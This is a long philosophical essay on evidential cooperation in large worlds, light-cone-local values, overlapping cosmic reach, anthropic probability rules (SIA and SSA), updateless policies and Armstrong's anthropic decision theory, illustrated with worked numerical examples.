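The argument does not require additive utility, though additivity makes it easier to follow. If only outcomes in Ann's light cone count toward her utility, and only people inside it affect those outcomes, then what distant people do does not affect her utility, however the outcomes combine. The first premise excludes some values that sound local. For example, Ann might want Earth to be the *first* place to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician in another galaxy could frustrate that wish by proving it sooner.

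Like ECL, the argument also assumes that people choose by looking at outcomes. Oesterheld says that his case appeals to this side of people's ethics, and that most people also follow rules. Someone with a rule against exploiting strangers might follow it toward distant strangers too, without caring how their lives go. That rule would give them a reason to cooperate that is independent of ECL.

Each premise can fail. Ann may also have a slight concern for distant suffering, and in a large enough world that concern might matter a lot. She may be unable to tell whether she is the Ann in this light cone or an identical one elsewhere. If her world is a simulation, whoever runs it can affect it from the host universe. Someone in her light cone may have wider concerns and be willing to pay her to act on them. The third premise also has a problem that arises from ordinary cosmology, even if her world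 is not a simulation.

### Neighbours who can reach some of the same galaxies

The third premise is false as stated, because light cones can overlap even when neither civilisation can reach the other. The calculations below apply elementary geometry to the distances Ord gives, but the results are not his.

Measured in today's distances, our event horizon is 16.5 billion light years away. Neighbours between 16.5 and 33 billion light years away are ones we can never reach, but they can reach some of the places we can. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, so the shell containing these neighbours is seven times as large as the region we can reach. If civilisations are equally common everywhere, there are about seven such neighbours for every civilisation we could reach.

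Most of these civilisations share only a little territory with us. If two civilisations are a distance D apart and each one's region has radius R, the shared fraction of each region is 1 − 3D/(4R) + D³/(16R³). This is 31% for a neighbour just past our event horizon, 20% at 20 billion light years, 8% at 25 billion and about 1% at 30 billion. The average over the whole shell, from D = R to D = 2R, is just under 8%.

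Older civilisations can be further away. Light crossed the map faster when the universe was smaller, so in the last five billion years it has covered more than five billion light years of today's map. A civilisation that began expanding five billion years ago at close to the speed of light could therefore share territory with us from a little over 38 billion light years away. Under the standard model, nothing more than 79.4 billion light years away can affect any place we could reach, however early it started. That limit is the sum of the 46.4 billion light years of the map that light has covered since the early universe, the 16.5 billion it can still cover, and our own reach of 16.5 billion.

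Slower travel shortens these distances. Ships that average half the speed of light travel half as far on the map, so two civilisations that set out today at that speed could settle the same galaxy only if they were less than 16.5 billion light years apart. Within that distance, a signal from one could reach the other.

So what some civilisations do can matter to Ann even though she can never reach them. If two civilisations set out at the same time and travel equally fast, each is the first to arrive in the nearer half of the region both can reach. The neighbours may therefore fill parts of Ann's light cone with whatever they like before anything from Earth gets there, although if they live 20 billion light years away, even light needs about 15 billion years to reach the midpoint. For these neighbours u_ij isn't zero, and if they make decisions somewhat as Ann's civilisation does, its willingness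 to make room for their values is evidence that they will make room for Ann's.

How much this should move Ann depends on how many such neighbours there are. Hofstadter's letter game needed only a tiny correlation because it had a million players. With seven other players, cooperating still costs $5 but can bring in at most $14, so each pair needs q − r above 5/14, or about 0.36. That is a lot to expect between people and beings with a separate evolutionary history, and the calculation leaves out how little territory most neighbours share with us. If civilisations were so common that we had millions of neighbours, a tiny correlation would be enough again, but many civilisations would then also be within our reach, and Ann could deal with them in the ordinary way. Oesterheld notes that nobody has found extraterrestrial life in the observable universe. This is only weak evidence that civilisations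 are rare, because the light we see from distant galaxies left them billions of years ago.

It is less clear whether Ann should also serve the values of agents whose light cones don't overlap hers. Oesterheld warns that cooperators who look for excuses to exclude others should expect to be excluded in return. He says they can safely exclude only agents who do not cooperate on this basis at all, because no cooperator loses by that. Agents with local values could add their own rule of helping only those whose light cones overlap theirs. If all their neighbours have local values too, they lose nothing by this rule, because help from further away has no value to them. But a neighbour with universe-wide values would lose by it and might respond by excluding Ann. So Ann could have some reason to serve the values of agents whose light cones don't overlap hers, but only because of what her neighbours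 might do inside her own light cone.

The third premise therefore needs an exception for neighbours like these. The argument still holds for everyone else, which in a large world means nearly everyone, including all civilisations beyond the limits above and, on the usual accounts, everyone in other bubble universes and Everett branches.

### Correlated choices on Earth

People on Earth share almost all of one another's light cones, so the argument does not apply to correlated choices among them. It also does not apply to Ann and the copy in the next room, because the copy's choice changes how much money Ann takes home.

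Oesterheld mentions that large elections are a common example in the decision-theory literature. A single vote rarely changes the result, but a voter may think that if she stays at home, others like her will too. He quotes the philosopher John Leslie's suggestion that thoughts such as "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?" help get people to the polls.

Suppose Ann cares only about her own valley. A day spent cleaning its river costs her $10, and each person who turns up makes the river worth ten cents more to her. Under causal decision theory, she should stay at home. But suppose the valley has 10,000 other residents, and each is two percentage points more likely to go if she does. Under evidential decision theory, she should go, because she should expect 200 more people to come if she does, which is worth $20 to her.

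There is some evidence that people reason like this. In prisoner's dilemma experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% defected when told nothing. One would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because it is no longer useful evidence once they know what the other player did. The standard explanation, however, is that people are being irrational. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and at least some of the six who cooperated did so for other reasons, including one who didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

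Oesterheld doubts that such reasoning matters much between people on Earth. Earth has few agents compared with the multiverse, and people usually meet repeatedly, so they can reward and punish one another directly. He also leans toward thinking that most people have no strong intuitions of this kind in daily life, and that those who take the reasoning seriously are therefore only weakly correlated with the rest. If Ann goes to the river because of an argument about correlation, her going may be evidence mainly about other residents who would act on the same argument. If there are only 50 of them, even a perfect correlation adds $5 to the ten cents she contributes herself, and she should stay at home.

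## When a small concern for distant outcomes changes what to do

Many people who call their values local would probably not say that suffering beyond the event horizon counts for nothing. Suppose Ann is one of them, and she gives good done outside her light cone a small weight e relative to good done inside it. If e is one in a million, a million lives saved outside count as much to her as one life saved inside. Distant agents can therefore do something she values, so her choice may depend on how they are likely to behave.

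### How faint a concern is enough

Ann can cooperate, which means doing something in her own light cone that agents elsewhere would value. Cooperating would reduce local good by c units.

Suppose N_d distant agents have non-local values that differ from hers. If she cooperates, each of them is more likely to cooperate by p_d, her acausal influence on that agent. When one of them does cooperate, the result is g units better by her non-local values, so she can expect to gain N_d × p_d × g. Another N_s distant agents share her non-local values. They would otherwise spend their effort on things she wants, so each one who cooperates costs her h units. Her influence on each of these agents is p_s, and she can expect to lose N_s × p_s × h. She should therefore cooperate when

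e × (N_d p_d g − N_s p_s h) > c.

If her values are purely local, e is zero and the condition fails for any positive cost. In an invented example where e is small, N_d is a billion, N_s is a hundred million, p_d is 0.001, g is 2, h is 1 and c is 0.5.

| Weight e | p_s | Distant gain minus distant loss | Worth to Ann | Should she pay 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 2,000,000 − 1,000,000 | 1 | Yes |
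| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 2,000,000 − 1,000,000 | 0.1 | No |
| Any | 0.02 | 2,000,000 − 2,000,000 | 0 | No |

With p_s at 0.01, the break-even weight is one in two million. If both groups had a thousand times as many agents, a weight of one in two billion would be enough. A larger population makes no difference in the bottom row, because the gain and the loss grow together. The bracket is positive only if p_s/p_d is less than N_d g/(N_s h), which is 20 with these numbers. Cooperation therefore serves Ann's non-local values only if she influences the agents who share them less than 20 times as strongly as she influences the others.

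The formula also fits Chi and Aldred's example with a million agents, where Ann gives up 97 cents by cooperating but can expect about $10.30 more from distant agents than if she defects. If she counts her own 97 cents in full and the money from distant agents at only a fraction e of its value, she should cooperate only if e is more than about 9%. A value of e that is more than enough in a world of a billion agents can be much too small in a world of a million.

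The gain g is especially hard to estimate. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances but must still reach a compromise. What Ann gets depends on which compromise they reach and how well strangers can guess what she would like.

### Influence on agents with other values

Nobody has measured p_s or p_d. Chi and Aldred call their ratio highly contested. Nguyen personally thinks we have enough influence over agents with different values for cooperation to be worthwhile.

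One reason to think so is that people with very different values often hold the same views about decision theory. If following the same decision theory is enough to make two agents' choices correlate, Ann should have considerable influence over people whose values differ from hers.

Finnveden considers this for two groups of people who already think about ECL: those who mainly want to bring about very good futures and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose someone in one group does the other a favour. Her choice is some evidence that distant members of the other group will return such favours, and some evidence that distant members of her own group will do favours too. The argument for ECL is almost the same for both groups, which suggests that her choice is about equally strong evidence about each. But she may already know from watching people how often they act on such arguments.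 Her choice is then weak evidence about people in general, and stronger evidence about people unusually similar to her, who may well share her values.

Finnveden is quite uncertain, but he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. At exactly 10%, he should help them whenever he could do more than ten times as much for their values as for his own.

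In the billion-agent example, p_d is exactly 10% of p_s, and cooperation serves Ann's non-local values. In Chi and Aldred's example, p_d has to be about a third of p_s for cooperation to serve those values, so at 10% Ann would lose more through like-minded agents than she gained through the others. Her concern for distant outcomes would then be a reason not to cooperate, however much weight she gave it. So people who accept Finnveden's guess can still disagree about ECL if they differ on how common their values are and how much agents can do for one another.

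DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more pessimistic. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide actions, at least those of humans and early AI systems. In Ann's terms, he expects p_s/p_d to be large. It is too large if it exceeds the limit, which is 20 in one of the examples above and about 3 in the other.

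Buhler argues in detail for a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* ("cause prio" is the choice of which problems to work on). He wrote the post in June 2023, warned that he was asserting his views more strongly than he held them, and later described it as superseded by DiGiovanni's work. He accepts that anyone should, in theory, cooperate in this way. But he thinks two agents need much more than the same decision theory for one's choice to be evidence about the other's. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even two versions of the same person on different days, hearing the same fact from different people, may draw different conclusions because of their mood or the speaker's manner.

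Buhler argues that when two agents do match this closely, the likely explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences. These origins also shape what people value, so the agents Ann influences probably have values like hers. Similarly, he says, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. He also gives the example of a woman who has just had lunch. She is obviously more likely to match her pre-lunch self than to match a stranger, picked at random from the multiverse, who accepts the reasoning behind ECL.

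The lunch example is too weak for Buhler's argument because it compares one individual with only one other. Suppose Ann's influence is 0.5 on a near-copy and one in a million on a random stranger. If there are a billion such strangers for every near-copy, her influence adds up to 1,000 across the strangers, compared with 0.5 on the near-copy. The comparison with animals is more relevant, since it concerns which explanation is more common overall. But related animals vastly outnumber unrelated lookalikes on Earth because animals reproduce, and it's hard to say whether near-copies of Ann similarly outnumber independently evolved reasoners. Agents with a shared origin can also disagree about values, as Finnveden's two groups do even though both are human.

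Buhler's point about fragility is a further problem for someone with only a faint concern for distant outcomes. Suppose all of Ann's influences are a thousand times weaker than in the billion-agent example. The ratios between them are unchanged, so a person with universe-wide values should still cooperate. But Ann's break-even weight rises from one in two million to one in two thousand, so a weight of one in a million, which was enough before, is now far too small.

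He adds that even if Ann does influence agents with other values, she can't tell which values those are. They would be whatever values happen to go with a mind that matches hers on this problem, and nothing suggests these are typical of cooperators in general. She might help the wrong people and get nothing in return. Working out the answer could also take more effort than the possible gain is worth.

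Defenders appeal to an abstract decision that Chi and Aldred think very different agents can share, which is whether to commit to cooperating with others who practise ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections that accompanies their introduction, adds that many kinds of agent will find this commitment natural and will face the choice in reasonably similar situations. A commenter called this claim a huge crux for how common and relevant ECL is, and was unconvinced by it but did not find it totally implausible.

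Ann has a particular reason to doubt the part about similar situations. Someone with universe-wide values has to decide whether ECL works, but Ann also has to decide whether her faint concern is worth acting on. Her decision may therefore be evidence mainly about agents whose concern is equally faint. If these agents are 1% of each group in the billion-agent example, the bracket falls from a million to 10,000 and the break-even weight rises to one in 20,000. Finnveden says people whose values are only partly universe-wide might face extra difficulties here, but that he hasn't worked out the details.

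### A small chance that correlation counts

Ann may also doubt that she should treat her choices as evidence at all. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that an altruist should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be right. (Oesterheld and Treutlein are among the co-authors.)

In their main example, Ann can take box B alone or both box A and box B. The boxes hold doses of a cure, each of which saves one life. Box A certainly contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected Ann to take B alone, and none if the predictor expected her to take both. On the causal view, she should take both, because this saves one more life whatever B contains. On the evidential view, if the predictor is 99% reliable, she should take B alone, because this saves 9.9 lives on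 average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

Suppose Ann gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being right. If she multiplies the lives at stake on each theory by its probability, she gets 0.088 for taking one box and 0.99 for taking both, so she should take both. For taking one box to be the better choice, the evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large. They grow if other people face similar problems and decide somewhat as she does, while the causal stakes stay the same. If her taking one box makes each of these people one percentage point more likely to do so, each adds 1% of the original evidential stakes, and 1,025 of them are enough.

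The wager depends on altruism, because the cures those other people obtain are not for Ann, but it doesn't depend on concern for places outside her light cone. MacAskill and colleagues get their large numbers from people who may live in the future, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, all of which would be in Ann's light cone. So the wager could give someone with local but altruistic values reason to take correlated choices inside her light cone seriously, without giving her any reason to act for anyone beyond it.

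For someone with a faint concern, the two small numbers multiply. The local cost c is the same on both theories, while the distant benefits count only on the evidential one. With a 1% credence in evidential decision theory, the condition becomes

0.01 × e × (N_d p_d g − N_s p_s h) > c.

In the billion-agent example, the break-even weight rises from one in two million to one in 20,000. A larger population can offset this increase, just as it offsets a small e.

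Whether anyone should hedge between decision theories like this is disputed. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a pair of cases. In one, taking both boxes gains a stick of gum on the causal view and loses a million doses of a cure on the evidential view. In the other, the stakes are reversed. Many people would take one box in the first case and two in the second, though neither theory on its own supports switching. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that hedging leads to a regress, because if Ann is unsure which decision theory is right, she should presumably also be unsure how to decide under that uncertainty, and one option is to follow the theory she thinks most likely. They leave the question open and argue only that if one should hedge, hedging will usually favor the evidential theory's choice.

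MacAskill and colleagues also discuss whether the evidential theory prevails too easily under their method. A similar complaint arises in debates about moral uncertainty, over whether we should maximise total or average welfare. If both views value a benefit equally in a world with one person, giving everyone that benefit in a world of n people is n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view, so the total view dominates almost any compromise between them. In reply, they point out that the evidential stakes can be smaller than the causal ones. Suppose Ann has an evil twin who always decides as she does and uses half as much money to undo her good work. This halves the stakes on the evidential view but doesn't change them on the causal view.

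Such cases are possible, but MacAskill and colleagues expect them to be very rare. On their account, the evidential stakes nearly always dominate in the world we probably live in.

Ann also can't infer from the large number of agents whether the distant effects are good or bad on balance. Suppose she thinks p_s in the billion-agent example is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The bracket is then either plus or minus a million, and its expected value is zero. If she shifts her odds to 51 to 49 in favour of the lower figure, the expected value becomes 20,000, which is worth 0.02 to her at a weight of one in a million. That is too little to justify giving up 0.5. But with a thousand times as many agents it would be worth 20, and she should give up the 0.5 because of a one-point shift in a guess.

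One reply, from the page of answers to objections, is that such unpredictable effects exist whether or not anyone practises ECL, so they are no special problem for it. That is a fair reply to someone with universe-wide values, who faces these effects in any case. But Ann has local aims that she can pursue with much better information, and it would be odd for her to give them up because of a 51% guess.

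### Whether a tiny weight should decide

If Ann adds up value, any positive weight will dominate her choices in a large enough world, provided the bracket is positive and grows with the population. For an infinite world, MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule on which Ann compares the expected value of her options in larger and larger regions centred on herself, and prefers an option if it stays ahead in every region beyond a certain size. They show that under this rule any non-zero credence in evidential decision theory is eventually enough. The same reasoning applies to any non-zero e. Only someone whose weight is exactly zero could ignore distant places, and hardly anyone knows her own values that precisely.

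This resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward and the tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify giving him your wallet. According to the page of answers to objections, ECL works differently. If Ann has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing each of a billion agents, she can be almost certain of influencing about a million of them. The comparison would hold only if she had a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one.

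That is a good answer to a worry about small probabilities, but Ann's weight isn't a probability. She may be nearly certain that her choice goes with a million distant benefits and still object to letting them decide what she does. An advocate of adding up can answer that she has already accepted the exchange rate. If one distant life is worth a millionth of a local life to her, and each further distant life is worth just as much, then a million of them are worth one local life. To reject this conclusion, she has to deny either that each further life counts as much as the one before or that a single exchange rate describes her values.

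She could take the first course by capping her concern for distant outcomes. Suppose good done outside her light cone can never be worth more than 10 units to her in total, with the first million units worth 5 and further units worth less and less. (One such formula is 10D/(D + 1,000,000), where D is the amount of distant good.) If the rest of the universe contained no good at all, adding a million units would be worth 5 to her, and she should be willing to give up 0.5 for it. If it already contained a billion units, adding another million would be worth only about 0.00001. In the large world that makes ECL attractive, the value she places on distant good would therefore be close to its cap before she made any choice.

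On this view, Ann's reason to relieve suffering in one distant place depends, strangely, on how well things are going in others. She could avoid this by limiting the value of the *difference* her choice makes, say to 1 unit. She should then give up 0.5 units for a million distant benefits however much good already exists. But the limit has conflicting implications if she faces a thousand such choices. She should cooperate in each one considered separately, because she would be giving up 0.5 units for something worth 1, but she should reject a policy of cooperating in all of them, because she would be giving up 500 units for something still worth at most 1.

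Concern that fades fast enough with distance would also limit the total. MacAskill and colleagues say that theories that discount value by distance would still support the wager unless the discount is steep, and that such theories are not regarded as leading contenders. That may be right about theories of what is good, but fading concern is a natural description of what someone like Ann might want.

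Alternatively, Ann could treat her local and distant concerns as two parties that must share her time and money. Finnveden intends his conclusions partly for people with several moral commitments, only some of which are universe-wide. For them, his advice is about what the universe-wide part of their values should bargain for. He thinks this probably describes most people's values more realistically than an account in which a single concern dominates.

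Suppose Ann has 1,000 spare hours a year and sets aside 1% of them for distant concerns. She should spend those ten hours on whatever serves those concerns best, which may well mean cooperating with distant agents. If she learns that the universe is a thousand times larger than she thought, she may change how she uses the ten hours, but she has no reason to increase them to ten thousand. She can also trade between her local and distant concerns. If two projects do equal good for her distant concerns, but one would set back her local concerns by 0.5 units and the other by 50, she can take on the first and decline the second.

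Choosing the shares is difficult. Ann can't simply turn a weight of one in a million into a share of one in a million, because that would give distant concerns less than four seconds of her 1,000 hours. Standard bargaining theory doesn't solve the problem either. A well-known rule due to the mathematician John Nash picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If Ann gives a fraction x of her effort to distant concerns, and each concern gains in proportion to the effort it receives, the product is proportional to e × x(1 − x). The best x is one half however small e is, so the rule gives distant concerns half of her effort however little she cares about them. Ann can use a version of the rule that gives one party more bargaining power, but then she has to decide how much, and her original weight doesn't determine that.

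People's reports about themselves fit a limit or a fixed share better than they fit simply adding up value. Finnveden says that learning how large the future might be should already have roughly "maxed out" how far abstract facts about high stakes can move him from selfish to altruistic action, so ECL can't move him much further. Someone who simply added up value would have no such limit. This is one person's impression, and it concerns selfishness rather than light cones, but it would be surprising if many people with a faint concern for distant places were willing to let it take over their lives after learning that the universe is large.

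A fixed share also makes cooperation less demanding without making it pointless. If Ann sets aside ten hours for distant agents, that is evidence that others with similarly mixed values will set aside a similar share of their own time. She gets less from them than if everyone gave all their time, but she also gives up much less. Whether those ten hours are well spent still depends on p_s and p_d. However she combines her concerns, cooperating won't help if it is mainly evidence that people who share her distant aims will neglect those aims.

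## Copies in other places and uncertainty about which light cone is one's own

Suppose that Ann does not care at all about distant places. The case against her acting for them still depends on her knowing which light cone is her own, and in a large enough world she may not know. If an exact copy of her lives beyond the event horizon, the two have the same memories and see the same sky, so neither can tell from what she has observed so far which of them she is.

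Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) distinguishes uncertainty about one's place in the world from uncertainty about what the world is like. Here, *self-locating uncertainty* means not knowing which of several agents with the same evidence one is. Lewis's two gods were in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares it to not knowing where the "you are here" arrow goes on a map.

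Ann can usually look after her own light cone without knowing which one it is, just as she could look after her house without knowing its postcode. The uncertainty matters when the same act would do good in one of the light cones she might be in and harm in another. She then needs a probability for being in each, and philosophers disagree about how to assign these probabilities when the number of copies is uncertain.

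### Two rules for the probabilities

The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that an agent should keep the ordinary probability of each world she could be in and, within each world, reason as if she were picked at random from her "reference class", the observers she counts herself among. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is that she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers she might be, across every world her evidence allows.

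Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, turns SIA and SSA into rules for updating. Under SIA, Ann multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have exactly her evidence. Under SSA, she multiplies it by the fraction of the reference class in that world who have that evidence. Either way, she rescales the results so they add up to one, then divides each world's probability equally among the observers in it she might be.

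The two rules often agree. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and on tails, all ten get red. You find yourself in a red jacket. Both the number and the fraction of people in red jackets are ten times as large on tails, so both rules give heads a probability of 1/11. The rules disagree when the coin changes how many people there are. If God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, all in identical rooms, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, while SIA gives it about one in a million.

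### A coin that decides how many copies there are

Suppose a fair coin toss determined how many light cones contain someone with Ann's evidence. Assume for now that these people are the only observers anywhere. If the coin landed heads, there is one such light cone, and acting lowers its value by 5. If it landed tails, there are three, with one such person in each, and acting raises the value of each person's own light cone by 2. Nobody has seen how the coin landed. The people with Ann's evidence all make the same decision, and none of them can affect another's light cone.

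| Agent | Value of acting | Should she act? |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, adds up all light cones | ½ × (−5) + ½ × (2 + 2 + 2) = +0.5 | Yes |
| Indexical, puts heads at 1/2 | ½ × (−5) + ½ × 2 = −1.5 | No |
| Indexical, puts heads at 1/4 | ¼ × (−5) + ¾ × 2 = +0.25 | Yes |

The agent in the top row cares about all the light cones, so she counts 6 under tails. The other two care only about their own, so they count 2. These two differ because one follows SSA and the other follows SIA. On SSA, everybody in the reference class has Ann's evidence whichever way the coin fell. SIA gives tails more weight because tails contains three times as many people Ann might be.

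The agent in the bottom row does what the altruist does, but she would not give up anything to help the copies. Their number matters to her only as evidence about which kind of light cone she is in. If tails had produced two copies instead of three, she would assign heads a probability of 1/3, acting would be worth −1/3, and she should not act. So a fact about someone she will never meet and doesn't care about can change how she should look after her own light cone.

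A less artificial case might be how easily intelligent life arises. If it arises easily, there are probably more people like Ann, and rivals within her own reach are also more likely. Under SIA, she should give more weight to possibilities with more people like her, so she has a reason to expect rivals, and perhaps to prepare for them.

The SSA figure of 1/2 depends on the universe being otherwise empty. Suppose there are a thousand inhabited light cones whichever way the coin lands, with one person in each, and that one of those people has Ann's evidence under heads and three do under tails. If all thousand are in her reference class, the fraction with her evidence is three times as large under tails, so SSA also gives heads a probability of 1/4, as it did with the jackets. This version seems closer to the large worlds that cosmologists describe. To keep heads at 1/2 in this case, Ann would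 need a reference class that excludes nearly everyone, and Carlsmith considers the lack of a settled way to define the class one of SSA's main faults.

SIA also has a well-known problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists don't yet know whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" who follows SIA is almost certain that the universe is the larger one before the physicists have run their experiment. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this, partly because SSA leads to similar presumption elsewhere, such as extreme confidence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. He also says infinities cause problems for both rules. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of Ann whichever way the coin landed, it is unclear what "three times as many" means.

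### Why an updateless policy splits into separate choices

An updateless agent seems to avoid these disputes, because she never asks which copy she is. Updateless agents sometimes give something up after one observation for the sake of what happens after another, as Ann did when she pressed the button that paid her copy $10. But an updateless agent cannot make such bargains across light cones if her acts have no effects there, so they give her no reason to help distant places.

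The definition in the post *SUDT* (short for "simple updateless decision theory") makes this easy to check. An agent has a prior probability for each possible world and chooses a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation she might make. The best policy has the highest expected utility under the prior. The argument below is a reconstruction from that definition, and the post does not state its result.

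Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and suppose each light cone i in that world contains one decision-maker, who observes o(w,i). The policy π tells her to do π(o(w,i)). Write v(w,i,a) for how well things go in that light cone if she does a, and m(w,i) for the weight that the updateless agent gives it. If she adds up value across light cones, as in the additive sums used earlier, the policy is worth

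V(π) = the sum, over all w and i, of P(w) × m(w,i) × v(w,i,π(o(w,i))).

Because no act affects another light cone, each term depends on the action for only one observation. The terms can therefore be grouped by observation, and changing what she would do on seeing a red sky doesn't affect the group for blue skies. Since a sacrifice in one group never raises the total in another, the best policy is the best action for each observation, chosen separately.

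If she weights all copies equally, she makes each separate choice as she would after ordinary updating under SIA. In the coin example, the updateless value of acting was 0.5 and the SIA value was 0.25. The first is twice the second because the prior expected number of copies is two (½ × 1 + ½ × 3), and doubling the value of every option doesn't change which is best. If she instead gives each world one unit of weight and divides it among the copies there, each light cone under tails counts for a third. Acting is then worth −1.5, as it was for the indexical agent who put heads at 1/2. The dispute between SIA and SSA therefore reappears as a dispute about how much weight to give each copy.

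The split into separate choices works only if what happens after one observation does not depend on what Ann would have done after a different one. *SUDT* discusses the *counterfactual mugging*, a case where it does. A predictor tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, the predictor asks Ann to choose between H, which saves the world, and T, which destroys it. If it lands tails, the predictor saves the world only if it expected her to choose T after heads. Once Ann learns that the coin landed heads and updates on that, H is plainly better, but a policy of choosing T saves the world 999 times in a thousand, and *SUDT* recommends it.

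One reader of the post objected that someone who cares only about the world he is in should still choose H. The reply was that giving a constant value to every world one is not in has the same effect here as updating, although the two can have different effects when a choice determines whether one exists at all. Ann's local values alone don't settle whether she should choose H or T, because "my light cone" might or might not include the one she would have had if the coin had landed tails. But even if she chooses T, she does so for a light cone that could have been hers, not for anyone beyond it.

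Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a series of bets that evidential reasoners accept one at a time although together the bets guarantee a loss. The argument works whichever probabilities the agents assign, but it requires that an agent's choice be evidence about what she would do elsewhere with different but "symmetric" information. For example, someone who sees red and someone who sees blue might face mirror-image problems. An evidential reasoner therefore can't always decide what to do after one observation without considering what she would do after another. If Ann's values are purely local, though, evidence about what a distant copy does on seeing blue has no value for her, so this complication affects only people with wider concerns.

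### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

In the coin example, changing either the agent's values or her probabilities could reverse her choice. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes leaving out the disputed probabilities. His agents decide using only the ordinary probability of each world, what they value, and how their decisions are connected.

He illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga introduced to the philosophical literature. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday, without being told the day. If a fair coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, a drug erases her memory of Monday and she wakes once more on Tuesday. "Thirders", who follow SIA, put the probability of heads at 1/3 when she wakes, and "halfers", who follow SSA, put it at 1/2. In Armstrong's version, each time Beauty wakes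 she can buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

Suppose she wants the money for a cause. She loses x once under heads and gains 1 − x twice under tails, so on Sunday a policy of buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) to her, which is 1 − 3x/2. She should want her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the *average* welfare of the Beauties who wake, the two gains under tails count as one, so buying is worth ½ − x and she should want them to buy only below £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but she has reached them without deciding how likely heads is on waking.

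Armstrong uses a principle of consistency to connect Sunday's plan to the later choice. This principle says that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. In another version of the problem, there is no Beauty on Sunday, and a machine creates either one person or two. For this version, he adds the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, options, probabilities and consequences are the same.

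On the average view, choosing whom to care about is the counterpart to choosing a reference class in SSA. If Beauty averages over ten other people as well as her copies, the most she will pay rises from £0.50 to about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of others grows.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) gives Beauty a different aim, which is to maximise the growth rate of her wealth. If she bets this way, the strategy she would choose beforehand matches the one she would choose on waking, and no series of bets can guarantee her a loss. That seems to depend on her carrying one stock of money from each waking to the next, which copies in separate light cones can't do.

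Selfish agents are harder to analyze. In Armstrong's example, the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White at random under heads, and both under tails. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she is indifferent to the heads world where Snow White exists instead. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that one because it has exactly her mind. The last column of the table applies Armstrong's distinctions to the light cones in the coin example, assuming that under heads the single copy was equally likely to be in any of the three.

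| What the agent values | Value of buying the coupon | Top price | Value of acting in the coin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total for all copies | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 | +0.5 |
| The average for all copies | ½ − x | £1/2 | −1.5 |
| Herself, physically | ½ − 3x/4 | £2/3 | +1/6 |
| Herself, psychologically | ½ − x | £1/2 | −1.5 |

The difference between the bottom two rows matters for local values. Ann should act if she is attached to one particular light cone, in which she might never have existed, because she is then in the position of the physically selfish Beauty. If she instead cares about whichever light cone contains a mind like hers, and about only one of them when there are several, she should not act. People who say they care only about their own light cone have probably never considered which of these they mean.

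For agents who are not exact copies, Armstrong uses a *self-confirming linking*. A linking is a limit on the combinations of choices that two agents could make, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. When two identical agents both believe that they will choose alike, they do. If they both believe that they will choose differently, they still reason in the same way and choose alike, so that linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then picks the option with the highest expected utility given the linking. Armstrong does not claim that this is the ideal decision theory. He also sets aside how unlike agents should divide what they gain, though agents with purely local values and light cones that do not overlap would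 have nothing to divide.

### The dispute over selfish agents

An earlier version of Armstrong's theory treated selfish agents like people who care about the average, and so gave them a top price of 1/2. Beluga argues for 2/3 in a pseudonymous blog post, *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In Beluga's argument, each of the machine's two cells already contains a gnome before the coin lands, and a gnome that sees a person appear in its cell takes on that person's goals. A person is certain to appear in a given gnome's cell under tails and has an even chance of appearing there under heads. A gnome that sees someone should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 and advise paying up to 2/3. This reasoning about probability is ordinary because the gnome would have existed either way. Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore the gnome's advice.

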